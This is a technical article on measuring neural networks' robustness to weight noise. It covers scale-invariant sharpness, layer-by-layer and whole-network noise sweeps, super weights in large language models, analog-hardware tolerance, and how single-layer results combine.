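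Kwon and colleagues list filter-wise scaling among the methods that cancel the rescaling of single neurons, but it fully cancels the rescaling only for a neuron's incoming weights. When the outgoing weights shrink, only one weight, or one channel of weights, changes in each filter of the next layer. If a filter has two weights of 1 and one shrinks to 0.1, the filter's norm falls only from 1.41 to 1.005. The noise in the shrunken weight therefore falls by only 29%, while the activation that weight multiplies becomes ten times as large.

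Adaptive sharpness applies the same idea to worst-case tests. Ordinary sharpness is the largest rise in loss from any perturbation of length ρ or less. Kwon and colleagues divide each weight's change by the size of that weight before measuring the length:

√(Σ (δ_i / |θ_i|)²) ≤ ρ

Adaptive sharpness lets large weights move further than small ones, and rescaling the weights doesn't affect the result. In image-classification experiments, its rank correlation with the generalisation gap (the difference between the loss on new data and on the training data) was 0.64, compared with 0.17 for ordinary sharpness. A rank correlation of 1 means that sharpness and the gap put the networks in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

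Andriushchenko and colleagues also define a random version of adaptive sharpness, which uses the relative noise θ(1 + ρZ). They tested adaptive sharpness on larger, more recent models. Among 56 image classifiers built from transformers (networks based on attention), the correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. So a network that tolerates weight noise well is not necessarily more accurate on new data.

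### Where relative noise falls short

Relative noise barely changes weights near zero, and in a pruned network with 90% of its weights at zero, it would change only the other 10%. On an analog chip with a noise floor, the zeros would become noisy too, so a test that uses only relative noise could overstate the pruned network's robustness.

Adding a small constant η to each weight's size solves this but weakens the protection against rescaling. Kwon and colleagues add one for numerical stability. With η = 0.01, a weight of 0.001 gets a scale of 0.011. If rescaling makes the weight ten times as large, its scale rises only to 0.020, less than twice the original. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) therefore describes the method as only partly scale-invariant.

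Kwon and colleagues argue that noise added to biases should have a fixed size, because some shifts can change a bias in a ReLU network without changing the function. But rescaling a layer multiplies its biases by c, so the effect of fixed-size noise again depends on how the layer is scaled. A test can leave the biases unperturbed if the question allows it.

Doubling the final layer's weights and biases doubles every score and every margin without changing any prediction. Under relative noise, it also doubles the fall in margin. When comparing networks, the tester should therefore divide the fall by the clean margin, or first divide the scores by their standard deviation, a correction that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe.

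The other problem comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every class's row of weights changes no probability, as Opazo explains, but it can greatly change the size of the weights. Suppose two classes have one weight each, 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 10 to both gives 10.5 and 9.5. Relative noise of 10% now moves each weight by about 1, the full difference between them, instead of about 0.05. Absolute noise would have the same effect on both versions. A shift this large is artificial, but even the common convention of fixing one class's row at zero doubles the squared norm on average, compared with rows centred on zero. Subtracting the average row from every row before setting the noise removes the ambiguity.

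*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proposes a curvature measure for one chosen layer that does not change when layers or neurons are rescaled. For the last layer, the exact measure is also unaffected by the row shift. Opazo shows that the row shift does change a simpler upper bound that other researchers have used in place of the exact measure.

Some changes to an attention layer's weights leave its output the same, but no rule based on the size of individual weights can cancel their effect on the perturbation. Attention compares words using the product of the query and key matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. In the basic form of attention, for example, applying the same rotation to the query and key vectors leaves the product unchanged. This rotation can turn a row of query weights from (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), and relative noise would then change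 only the first weight. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that existing sharpness measures fail for transformers because of such symmetries. This may explain the weak correlations in transformers, but Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest another reason, that the right measure depends heavily on the data.

Da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measure sharpness there. Miyagawa's *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) develops a general theory along the same lines but tests its main bound only on a network with 10 hidden neurons trained on 25 examples. Filter normalisation is easier to apply, but *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that it does not prevent a "value explosion" in some networks.

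To check whether a ranking of layers depends on the scale of the weights, a tester can multiply one layer of a ReLU network by 2, divide the next by 2, confirm that the clean outputs still match, and run the sweep again. If the layers' ranking changes, it depends on that scale. Readers can see which matching rule the tester used if the report gives three numbers for each scope: σ, the total length of the perturbation, and that length as a fraction of the weights' own length.

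## Testing one layer at a time

A layer sweep perturbs each layer in turn. It is simple to run, but small mistakes can change the ranking of the layers, and the result is easy to overinterpret.

### How to run a sweep

1. **Measure the baseline.** Run the trained network on the test data and record its score. If a language model picks its words at random, switch that off or repeat the baseline several times, because the score would otherwise vary without any perturbation.
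2. **List the layers.** Write down every module or block in the sweep and how many weights it has. As the Mamba tests showed, a sweep by block and a sweep by matrix type can point to different weak spots.
3. **Choose the noise levels.** The lowest should barely affect the score and the highest should badly damage most layers. A trial run on an early, a middle and a late layer usually gives a good idea of the range. Use the same matching rule for every layer.
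4. **Choose the seeds.** A seed is a number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed always gives the same noise. Each layer and level needs several.
5. **Perturb one layer and run the test.** Everything except the weights should stay the same. In *Breaking Visual Conventions*, for example, Feng and colleagues compare the image generator's predictions with and without noise from the same half-finished image.
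6. **Restore the trained weights.** Copy them back from a saved version before the next trial, as the software in Howard (2025), in *GoldenTransformer*, does. Subtracting the noise again can leave small rounding errors. If a script skips this step, the damage builds up and the layers it tests last look the most fragile.
7. **Repeat the baseline.** It should match the first one exactly.

The number of perturbed networks is the number of layers times the number of levels times the number of seeds. An invented image classifier with four layers, four noise levels and 20 seeds needs 4 × 4 × 20 = 320. Suppose it has ten classes and a clean accuracy of 90%, and the sweep gives these average accuracies:

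| Layer | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 80% | 41% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 88% | 74% | 11% |
| C | 90% | 89% | 86% | 70% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 88% | 79% |

The two middle columns show whether A or B is more fragile. At the lowest perturbation level, the layers have almost the same accuracy, and at the highest, A and B have both fallen to about 10%, which is what guessing would give. It also helps to record the spread of the 20 scores behind each average, because it distinguishes a layer that always loses ten points from one that usually loses nothing but occasionally fails completely.

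### Noise in AlexNet

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman ran an early sweep of this kind in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They tested AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among its top five guesses. The trained network scored 79.1%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. They first perturbed all the layers at once, but switched to one at a time because the effect depended so much on the layer.

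At a noise level of 1, the noise had the same standard deviation as the chosen layer's weights, with a separate standard deviation for the biases. The convolutional layers closest to the image were generally the most fragile. At level 1, noise in any layer after the second convolutional one reduced accuracy by less than 6% of its original value.

Setting random weights to zero gave a similar pattern. Zeroing half the weights in the first convolutional layer cut accuracy to 26.9%, and doing the same in the second cut it to 60.7%. Accuracy stayed at 70.8% or more for each of the other three convolutional layers. Two of the dense layers could each lose 80% of their weights with a drop of less than 5%. Training had randomly switched off units in those two layers, so the network had already learned to do without some of them.

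Each result is an average of only three to five runs. For the noise comparisons, Cheney and colleagues report p-values of up to 0.0495. The usual approximation to their test gives this value when three runs on one layer all score below three runs on another, but an exact calculation gives 0.10. The first layer's fragility is large enough to leave little doubt, but small differences between the later layers are uncertain.

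Early layers are not always fragile either. VGG-16, a deeper classifier, lost only 3.56% of its accuracy when its second layer was perturbed at noise level 1, and 15.3% at level 2. Cheney and colleagues give upper limits of 5.03% and 23.9% for the later layers, so perturbing some of them may have caused larger losses.

The pattern in AlexNet may arise because an early error passes through more layers and has more chances to grow. Cheney and colleagues doubt that this fully explains it, because the damage levelled off from the third convolutional layer onwards instead of continuing to shrink. They suggest that later layers receive the same information from several inputs, whereas the first layer has only the pixels, an idea that is consistent with the sweep but not tested by it.

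### Picture naming in a language model

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger sweep on LLaVA 1.6, a language model that can answer questions about images. They wanted to compare its mistakes with those of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The model had to name the object in each of 175 test pictures with one word.

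The language part of LLaVA has 40 layers. In each trial, Yang and colleagues chose one layer and a share of its hidden units, from 10% to 100% in ten steps. They applied multiplicative noise to the weights attached to those units, with a standard deviation from 1.1 to 2.0, also in ten steps. They used 50 seeds for each combination, which makes 40 × 10 × 10 × 50 = 200,000 perturbed models. Each model tried to name the 175 pictures and ten warm-up pictures, making 37 million attempts in total.

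This noise is very strong. The random factor reverses the sign of 18% of the altered weights at a standard deviation of 1.1, and of 31% at 2.0. The sweep therefore shows what happens when much of a layer stops working, but provides little evidence about how precisely a chip has to store the weights.

A separate classifier sorted the answers into eight types. For a picture of a cat, "dog" is a semantic error and "mat" is a formal error, meaning a real word that sounds similar. A neologism is an invented word unlike the right one. The mix of errors changed with depth:

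- With noise in layers 0 to 5, the model gave no response about 55% of the time and a neologism about 15% of the time. It was right about 25% of the time.
- Layers 10 to 25 produced the widest mix, with semantic errors, formal errors, unrelated words and nonwords all fairly common.
- With noise in layer 39, the last one, about 80% of the answers were correct and only about 5% were missing.

These are averages over all the noise levels and shares of units. Yang and colleagues also grouped the trials by how evenly the model spread its probability over possible words, a sign of how badly the noise had disrupted it. The errors appeared in the same order whether the noise was in early, middle or late layers. Semantic errors came first, and neologisms and missing answers became the main errors as the disruption grew. An earlier study by the same group, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce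 Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), found a similar order as the noise increased. So the depth seems to determine mainly how much harm a given amount of noise does, and the amount of harm determines the type of error. This would be a simpler explanation for the averages than each depth handling a different part of naming.

In the study, adding noise to layer 22 gave the best match between the pictures the model got wrong and those the patients got wrong, with a rank correlation of 0.514. This doesn't mean that layer 22 is the most fragile. As Yang and colleagues recognise, the match may be best in the middle layers partly because, with noise there, the model neither gets most pictures right nor fails to answer for most of them.

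### Sweeps with too little noise

In smaller sweeps of transformers, weak noise can make layers hard to rank. Howard flipped single bits in the first ten layers of GPT-2, a small language model, with 30 seeds per layer, and measured perplexity on 100 short lines of text. The flips affected only the mantissa, the part of a stored number that holds its digits, so no flip could change a weight by more than half its value. Only the layer numbered 7 differed significantly from the baseline. This is weak evidence that layer 7 is special, because testing ten layers with a 5% false-alarm rate for each would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time even if no layer mattered.

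Howard also added noise to DistilBERT, a text classifier, and found that accuracy dropped for all ten layers tested. DistilBERT normally has six layers, though, so it's unclear what some of those trials changed. The test set had only 50 film reviews, so misclassifying one more review lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-PEFT Probing*, looked for layers worth fine-tuning in the image-processing parts of two models. They perturbed the outputs of the attention matrices instead of the stored weights, so this was strictly an activation test, but it also required choosing a noise level. In InternVL2-1B, adding weak noise to layers 8 to 15 lowered a benchmark score of 45.67 by 0.33 points, and adding it to layers 16 to 23 lowered the score by 0.07. Repeated runs differed by about 0.3 points anyway. Passing the same outputs through a random extra layer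 instead lowered the score by 15.8 points for layers 8 to 15 and by less than 5 for the layers on either side.

The stronger test didn't separate the layers in the other model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. All four groups of layers scored slightly higher with the random layer than without it. A tester who gets a result like that has to raise the noise or report that the sweep produced no ranking.

### What a fragile layer shows

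If noise in one layer ruins the output, the rest of the network cannot compensate for that damage, even though it is intact. The result supports no broader conclusion about a fragile layer, and it applies only to the kind and amount of noise tested.

Losing an ability when one layer is perturbed does not show that the layer stores that ability. LLaVA mostly stopped answering when its first few layers were noisy, but every later layer depends on their output. The later layers could contain all the model's information about cats and still fail because their input is corrupted.

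If a network fails when one layer is perturbed in a sweep, that doesn't show that its ordinary mistakes begin in that layer. The tester caused the failure by changing the weights. The weights are usually intact in everyday use, and a wrong answer may come from an unusual input or from something the network never learned.

Even without any change to the weights, "the layer responsible for a failure" can mean several things. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied language models whose inputs contained typos, scanning errors and similar corruptions. They compared three ways of finding the responsible layer:

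- **Sensitivity:** where the activations for the clean and corrupted inputs differ most.
- **Causality:** where putting back the clean activations most often restores the right answer.
- **Repair:** where a small trained adapter recovers the most accuracy.

The three methods gave different answers. In Llama-3, for example, the difference between clean and corrupted activations grew with depth, but restoring clean activations worked best at layer 1. The rank correlation between these two measures, sensitivity and causality, was between −0.72 and −0.88 across the layers of Llama-3 and Phi-3.5, the two models on which the restoration method was reliable enough. Adapters harmed performance on maths problems most when placed in the early layers that the restoration test had picked out. Labiosa and colleagues think this is because an early adapter also disturbs all the later layers, which were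 working properly.

They acknowledge that the correlations rest on limited data, because neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each model provides only about three to five independent data points. All the perturbations were in the inputs, so the study can't show whether a weight sweep would agree with any of the three measures. But it does give a good reason to check before assuming that a layer that is fragile to weight noise is also the source of a problem or the best place to fix it. Xia and colleagues found that the layers that tolerated perturbation best often gained the most from fine-tuning, which would make the fragile layers a poor choice for fine-tuning.

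### Damage that skip connections hide

Suppose a block with a skip connection receives a signal of length 10 and adds a vector of length 1 to it. If noise replaces that vector with a random one of the same length, the output typically changes by about 1.4 (√2), or 14% of the incoming signal's length. Without the skip connection, the same noise would replace the next layer's entire input. A block can therefore do well in a sweep because it adds little to the signal, even if noise completely scrambles what it adds.

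Perturbing one layer may also cause damage that doesn't yet affect the answer. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) replaced the weights of one layer with values predicted by a regression, and perplexity rose by 16%, to 26.22. A layer-by-layer sweep would have passed that layer, but doing the same to nine or more layers pushed perplexity above 100,000. The paper attributes this to small errors that build up over the model's 30 layers.

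How much of a perturbation a network absorbs varies from model to model. In Labiosa and colleagues' tests with corrupted inputs, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B had by the last layer removed 21% to 60% of the initial difference in activations. The other three models removed almost none of it, except when the corruption swapped words for others that sound the same.

### Layers of different sizes

AlexNet's first convolutional layer has 34,848 weights with a standard deviation of 0.056. Its first dense layer has 37.7 million weights with a standard deviation of 0.0023. At noise level 1, the perturbations to these layers have total lengths of about 10 and 14, so scaling the noise to each layer's weights happened to make the two lengths roughly comparable.

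If both layers had received the same absolute noise of 0.056, the dense layer's perturbation would have had a length of 343, and that layer might have looked like the least robust part of the network.

The share of weights removed from a layer also doesn't show how many were removed. Half of the first convolutional layer is about 17,000 weights, and 80% of the first dense layer is about 30 million, yet removing the 17,000 did far more damage. If each weight has the same chance of failing, the dense layer will have over 1,000 times as many failures, so an engineer can't tell from the ranking alone which layer will cause more trouble.

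### When one weight accounts for the damage

A single weight can also make a layer fragile. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 other very large weights to zero, some larger than this one, left accuracy at 69.22% and perplexity at 6.08.

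They call such a number a super weight. The one in Llama-7B is in layer 2, in the matrix that narrows the feed-forward signal back to its normal width. It multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one, which the skip connections carry through the rest of the model at the same size. So skip connections can spread damage as well as hide it. Without the super weight, the enormous activation shrinks by 75% and the model puts too much probability on very common words and punctuation.

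For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After Yu and colleagues set one weight to zero, the model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%. That weight alone is unlikely to have stored the fact that winter is cold. When they restored the enormous activation but left the weight at zero, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so much of what it needed was still elsewhere.

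A super weight can make the result of a sweep depend on luck. Suppose a tester sets a random 10% of the weights in the matrix containing it to zero. If the super weight survives, as it does in nine trials out of ten on average, perplexity rises only to about 6. Otherwise, it jumps to about 1,200. The average is then about 126, although no single trial comes near it. With three seeds, there is a 73% chance that all three miss the super weight and the layer looks safe. A test that corrupts one random weight per trial would almost never hit the super weight, because the matrix has about 45 million weights.

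Yu and colleagues find these weights by running a single prompt and looking for spikes in both the input and output of the same matrix. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer, usually in early layers, although their list for OLMo-7B includes one in layer 24. A tester who suspects a super weight can repeat the sweep while keeping that weight at its trained value. If the layer is no longer fragile, that weight was responsible for the fragility.

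Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. In five, they set the weights from Yu and colleagues' list to zero, and the models collapsed. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights instead, and nothing happened. They conclude that the effect is not universal, but their test doesn't establish this, since a super weight need not be the largest weight. The spike method might have found one in those models too.

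Mixture-of-experts models may be less vulnerable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to many of these models. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single weights that were just as crucial. Every model had candidates, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text without them. Its three critical weights were in three of the "super experts".

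### Scores that stop falling

When adding noise to several layers separately reduces accuracy to the level of guessing each time, as with A and B in the invented sweep, the tester needs to compare those layers using less noise or a measure that can keep getting worse, such as the loss.

A severely damaged model can still score above chance on a multiple-choice test. When Subramanian and colleagues set two super weights in OLMo-7B to zero, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Wesel found that a damaged Qwen3-MoE also scored above chance on a multiple-choice test while writing nonsense in conversation. These tests compare only the probabilities of the listed answers, so the right one can rank highest even if the model would never have written any of them.

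Perplexity can become infinite, as it did for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in Subramanian and colleagues' experiments. A single infinite result makes the average for the whole layer infinite. The median and the share of trials that failed completely are then more useful.

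## Testing all trainable parameters at once

To measure how much noise a network tolerates on a chip that disturbs every layer, the tester has to perturb all layers at once and increase the noise until performance falls too far.

### How to run the test

"All trainable parameters" can mean several things, so the tester first lists the weights to alter and then applies one noise rule to every tensor (array of weights) on the list. With relative noise, for example, the noise level σ is the same throughout the network. If some layers get a smaller σ than others, a single value of σ no longer describes the test.

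Each trial needs one complete set of random weight errors, which represents one programmed chip and stays fixed for the whole test set. Redrawing the errors for each question would hide how much results vary between chips. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng and colleagues draw one set per seed and reuse it for every question and every step of generating an answer. *ASSERT* (2026) treats weight errors in image generators the same way, but also adds noise to the results of the multiplications and redraws that noise every time.

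The tester repeats this with several draws at each noise level and plots average performance against σ. The tolerance is the noise level at which the curve crosses a limit chosen beforehand. Suppose the invented four-layer classifier, whose clean accuracy is 90%, scores 89.2% with noise of 0.04 in every layer and 87.2% with noise of 0.06. If the limit is a loss of two percentage points, a straight line between these results crosses 88% at 0.052. This estimate can be inaccurate where the curve bends sharply, which is another reason to take small steps near the limit.

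Tasks with different chance levels need another adjustment. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) divides the rise in error by the distance between the clean error and the error from guessing:

normalised accuracy = 1 − (noisy error − clean error) / (chance error − clean error)

Normalised accuracy is 100% when noise causes no loss and 0% when the network is guessing. In simulations of 11 networks on analog hardware, with 24 repeats each, noise raised the error of the image classifier ResNet-18 by 17.4 percentage points and that of the language model ALBERT by 16.4. ALBERT still had the lower normalised accuracy, at 67.8% against 74.9%, because its error without noise was only about 51 points below chance level, compared with 69 for ResNet-18.

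The same study retrained the networks to cope with noise, then increased one hardware fault at a time and interpolated to find the level at which normalised accuracy fell to 99%. ResNet-18 reached this limit when memory-cell noise was 1.2 times its normal level, and one of the language models reached it at 3 times. Because the networks already had the normal amount of noise at the start of the test, these figures measure the safety margin on that hardware, not the total noise the networks can tolerate.

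A tolerance read from the average curve doesn't guarantee that every chip will meet the limit. If the draws spread evenly around the average, about half the chips will miss the limit at that tolerance. A manufacturer that needs 95% of its chips to pass should plot the score that 95% of the draws reach and find where that curve crosses the limit.

### Diffusion and left-to-right language models

Feng and colleagues used whole-network noise to compare language models that write from left to right with diffusion models, which generate text in rounds. In simulations, they added relative noise, θ(1 + σZ), to every linear layer on the analog chip, but not to the embeddings or output head.

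To check that differences in size or training weren't responsible for the result, they trained two matched pairs of small models under aligned settings. They measured damage as the relative increase in loss. The table gives their results with the linear layers on analog chips, at a noise level of 0.15.

| Model | Clean loss | Loss on the chips | Increase | Noise level at a 2% increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
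| Left-to-right, 45 million parameters | 3.412 | 3.451 | 1.14% | 0.19 |
| Diffusion, 45 million | 3.465 | 3.494 | 0.84% | 0.27 |
| Left-to-right, 125 million | 3.183 | 3.207 | 0.75% | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, 125 million | 3.236 | 3.242 | 0.19% | 0.58 |

The diffusion models tolerate 1.4 and 2.1 times as much noise as their left-to-right partners. However, a diffusion model's loss is usually an upper bound on the quantity that a left-to-right model's loss measures exactly, so the same percentage increase may not mean quite the same thing for both.

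Comparing only the losses under noise would have made the left-to-right model look more robust. In both pairs, it still has the lower loss on the chips because it started with the lower loss. Likewise, the accuracy gap between two noisy models is the gap between the clean ones minus the difference in how much accuracy each loses to noise, so it can't measure robustness by itself.

Comparing scores under noise can also understate a difference in robustness when the more robust model starts with a lower score. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B scored 4.6 points higher than the diffusion model LLaDA-8B without noise. Under noise, Llama-3 fell 23.6 points to 51.2%, and LLaDA fell 7.4 points to 62.8%. LLaDA led by 11.6 points under noise, but the difference between the two drops was 16.2 points.

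The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, but Llama-3 was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens and its prompts included eight worked examples instead of five, so they aren't a matched pair. A 2% relative loss for Llama-3 is only about 20 of the 1,319 questions, and the main noise sweep used three draws per level, so the limits of 0.03 and 0.09 for this pair are less certain than the large gap at 0.15.

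The advantage also appeared in a simulation with two open diffusion models and two left-to-right models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The left-to-right models had higher average accuracy without noise, but no longer did at a noise level of 0.1. At 0.3, the diffusion models scored 20 to 45 percentage points higher on each of the eight benchmarks.

The number of rounds a diffusion model uses greatly affects how much accuracy it loses to noise. With 64 rounds, noise reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 38.1% to 22.7%. With 512, accuracy fell only from 74.1% to 71.2%, but each answer took 5.58 seconds instead of 0.73. At 64 rounds, LLaDA looks less robust than Llama-3 by relative loss (40.4% of its accuracy against 31.6%) but more robust by absolute loss (15.4 percentage points against 23.6).

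Feng and colleagues also tested whether diffusion models do well because errors average out over the rounds. If so, drawing new weight errors in every round should have helped, but it gave no consistent advantage. Making the model wait before settling on a word did help. When they delayed a forced choice from round 0 to round 8 in the 45-million-parameter model, their measure of how far the text then diverged fell from 0.835 to 0.265. They think diffusion models are more robust partly because these models can leave uncertain words open until more of the text is in place.

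### Quantised and full-precision code models

*Smaller = Weaker?* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests whether quantising a model makes it more or less robust to noise in its weights. The researchers used code-writing models from four families, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, and counted a programming problem as solved if the generated program passed every test. They added Gaussian or uniform noise at levels of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01, without scaling it to the size of the weights.

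With noise below 0.001, the quantised and full-precision versions performed about equally well. From 0.003 upwards, the quantised ones generally solved more problems, and at 0.005 and above many of the full-precision models collapsed. Quantisation reduced clean performance by an average of only 0.36% with 8 bits and 1.19% with 4, so the large gaps under noise can't be due mainly to differences in clean performance.

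There were exceptions. The full-precision version of CodeGen-2B did better than the quantised one from 0.003 upwards. Both versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell almost to zero at 0.01, although the quantised version was well ahead at 0.005. The two versions of StarCoder-3B differed little under uniform noise, although the quantised one had a clear advantage under Gaussian noise, possibly in part because the noise levels aren't equivalent. The level is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise, but for uniform noise it is the largest possible change, and the standard deviation is only 58% of that. Uniform noise at 0.005 is therefore about as strong as Gaussian noise at 0.003.

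A more serious problem is that the noise may have been added to different parameters in the two versions. Fang and colleagues added noise only to "gradient-related parameters". In PyTorch, weights stored as integers can't have gradients, so a script that selects parameters this way would skip the quantised matrices and alter only parameters still stored as floating-point numbers, such as the normalisation scales. The quantised models would then look more robust because most of their weights never changed. The number of parameters altered in each version would settle the question, but their description of the method doesn't include it. Until someone checks this, the study is weak evidence that quantisation itself protects a model against noise.

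### What the curve hides

Two networks can have the same tolerance for different reasons. Suppose networks P and Q each have four layers. P has one weak layer, the second, while Q's layers are equally fragile. The table shows how much relative noise of 0.1 typically changes the margin. It assumes that the linear estimate holds, so the squares of the separate layers' effects add up.

| Layers perturbed | Network P | Network Q |
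|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 only | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Any other single layer | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All four | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| All except layer 2 | 0.52 | 1.21 |

P and Q have the same whole-network results at every noise level, and both have a tolerance of 0.1 if the limit is a typical change of 1.40. But keeping layer 2 free of noise raises P's tolerance to 0.27 and Q's to only 0.12. Q's tolerance would reach only 0.20 even with three of its four layers free of noise.

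In quantisation tests, a few layers cause most of the accuracy loss in some networks but not in others. In *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020), leaving the 10 most sensitive of 82 layers unquantised reduced the relative accuracy loss of EfficientNet-b0, an image classifier, to 0.65%. For the language model BERT, the study found no small set of layers that could be left unquantised to fix the loss. The study chose layers by testing them one at a time, which works well when a few layers cause most of the damage. A tester can also look for the cause by removing the noise from a few layers while the rest stay noisy.

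### Perturbing everything except one layer

In an all-but-one test, the tester perturbs the whole network, restores the trained weights of one layer and measures how much performance recovers. It's best to reuse the same random errors for each layer, so that any difference between the results comes from the choice of layer rather than from chance. The noise should be close to the tolerance, because a badly damaged network may show no improvement whichever layer the tester restores.

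*CiMBA* (2025) tested Dorado Fast, a network with about 470,000 weights that reads DNA sequences from an electrical signal, by keeping one part of the network digital at a time and running the rest on simulated analog hardware. The first convolutional layer was highly sensitive, although it has only 80 weights. As the analog memory drifted over about 11 days, the network lost more than 7% of its accuracy, but computing that layer digitally reduced the loss to 4.17%. The paper attributes the layer's sensitivity to each output depending on only five memory cells, which gives errors little chance to average out.

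An all-but-one test can also disagree with a layer sweep. Suppose noise in either of two layers is enough to reduce accuracy from 90% to 10%. Both layers appear fragile in a sweep, but restoring either one in an all-but-one test doesn't improve accuracy, because the other is still noisy. The opposite can happen if two layers can each compensate for the other. Perturbing only one does little harm, so both appear robust in a sweep, but when both are noisy, restoring either one may recover the lost accuracy.

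Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, ran both kinds of test on groups of blocks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They rounded either one group to 4 bits or everything except that group. On a set of puzzles about the order of objects, the group made up of the 20 blocks after the first two mattered most in both tests. Of the four groups, rounding only this one gave the lowest accuracy (43.18%), and sparing only this one gave the highest (47.55%). The model has only 32 blocks, however, so the group's size alone could explain both results.

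On GSM8K, the tests disagreed:

| Group of blocks | Only this group rounded | Everything else rounded |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 60.30% | 63.43% |
| Next 20 | 58.95% | 60.94% |
| Next 8 | 61.96% | 62.16% |
| Last 2 | 61.39% | 63.30% |

Rounding only the 20-block group lowered the score most, but sparing that group helped least. Sparing only the first two blocks left 30 rounded, including those 20, yet that model scored 4.5 points higher than the one with just the 20 rounded. This could not happen if each rounded block lowered the score by a fixed amount. Shao and colleagues think the disagreement probably comes from randomness in the generated text, and the ranges they report over eight seeds overlap. For fine-tuning, they chose the first two blocks, which had the largest difference between the two columns.

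The choice of test may matter less in practice. *Q-PACE* (2026) describes a method for choosing which layers of a language model to store in 4 bits and which in 16. The method normally estimates the effect of rounding each layer by starting from the unrounded model, but the paper also reports a version that starts from a fully rounded one. Both versions worked well on a model with 350 million parameters, and the normal one was slightly better.

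### Adding layers one at a time

In a cumulative test, the tester starts with the trained network and perturbs one layer, then a second as well, and so on until all the layers are noisy. A sudden fall in performance shows which layer's perturbation triggered it, but that layer isn't necessarily the most fragile.

The cat example shows why. Changing the first weight lowers the margin by 0.75, and then changing the second lowers it by another 0.60. In the opposite order, changing the second weight lowers the margin by 0.80, and then changing the first lowers it by another 0.55. The total drop is 1.35 either way, but whichever weight changes first accounts for more of it.

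The order in which layers are perturbed affects how much each one appears to contribute, even when the layers are identical. When noise is added to Q's four layers one after another, the typical change in margin is 0.70 after the first layer, then 0.99, 1.21 and 1.40, so the last layer adds only 0.19. P's weak layer stands out in any position, adding 1.30 if it is first and 0.88 if it is last. Measuring accuracy can distort the comparison further, because once accuracy has fallen to chance, adding noise to another layer appears to do no harm.

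According to *All for 1-Bit* (2026), changing a layer has the same effect regardless of earlier changes only if the errors are independent and their effects add up. In a real network, later layers can amplify an earlier error or compensate for it.

Averaging over several random orders reduces the problem. *CoopQ* (2025) does this with language models, lowering the precision of one layer at a time until every layer has changed, then starting again in a new order. Every layer starts at a moderately high precision, because going straight from full precision to very few bits does so much damage that the estimates vary widely.

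A layer's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. The measure comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In the cat example, the first weight's value is (0.75 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.65 and the second's is (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70, which add up to the full fall of 1.35. For a model with 32 blocks, ten random orders take about 320 tests per noise draw, while testing every combination of blocks would take more than four billion.

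## Whether single-layer results predict whole-network damage

A layer sweep produces one number per layer. For small, independent random noise, adding these numbers gives a good estimate, on average, of the damage from changing every layer at once. For changes that are large or coordinated between layers, the sum can be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

### Splitting the rise in loss

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

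ℒ(θ + δ) ≈ ℒ(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry of H measures how much the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. The product δᵀHδ multiplies every entry by the changes in its two weights and adds up the results.

Deng, Sharify and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming*, group the weights by layer, which splits the last term in two:

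½ δᵀHδ = ½ Σ_l δ_lᵀ H_ll δ_l + Σ_(l<m) δ_lᵀ H_lm δ_m

The first sum contains the within-layer terms, and the second contains the cross-layer terms, one for each pair of layers. A test of layer l alone measures that layer's within-layer term and its share of g·δ. It misses all the cross-layer terms, because each is zero unless both layers in the pair change.

The Hessian of a large network is far too big to calculate, but four evaluations are enough to measure the interaction between two layers:

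I_lm = ℒ(both changed) − ℒ(only l changed) − ℒ(only m changed) + ℒ(neither changed)

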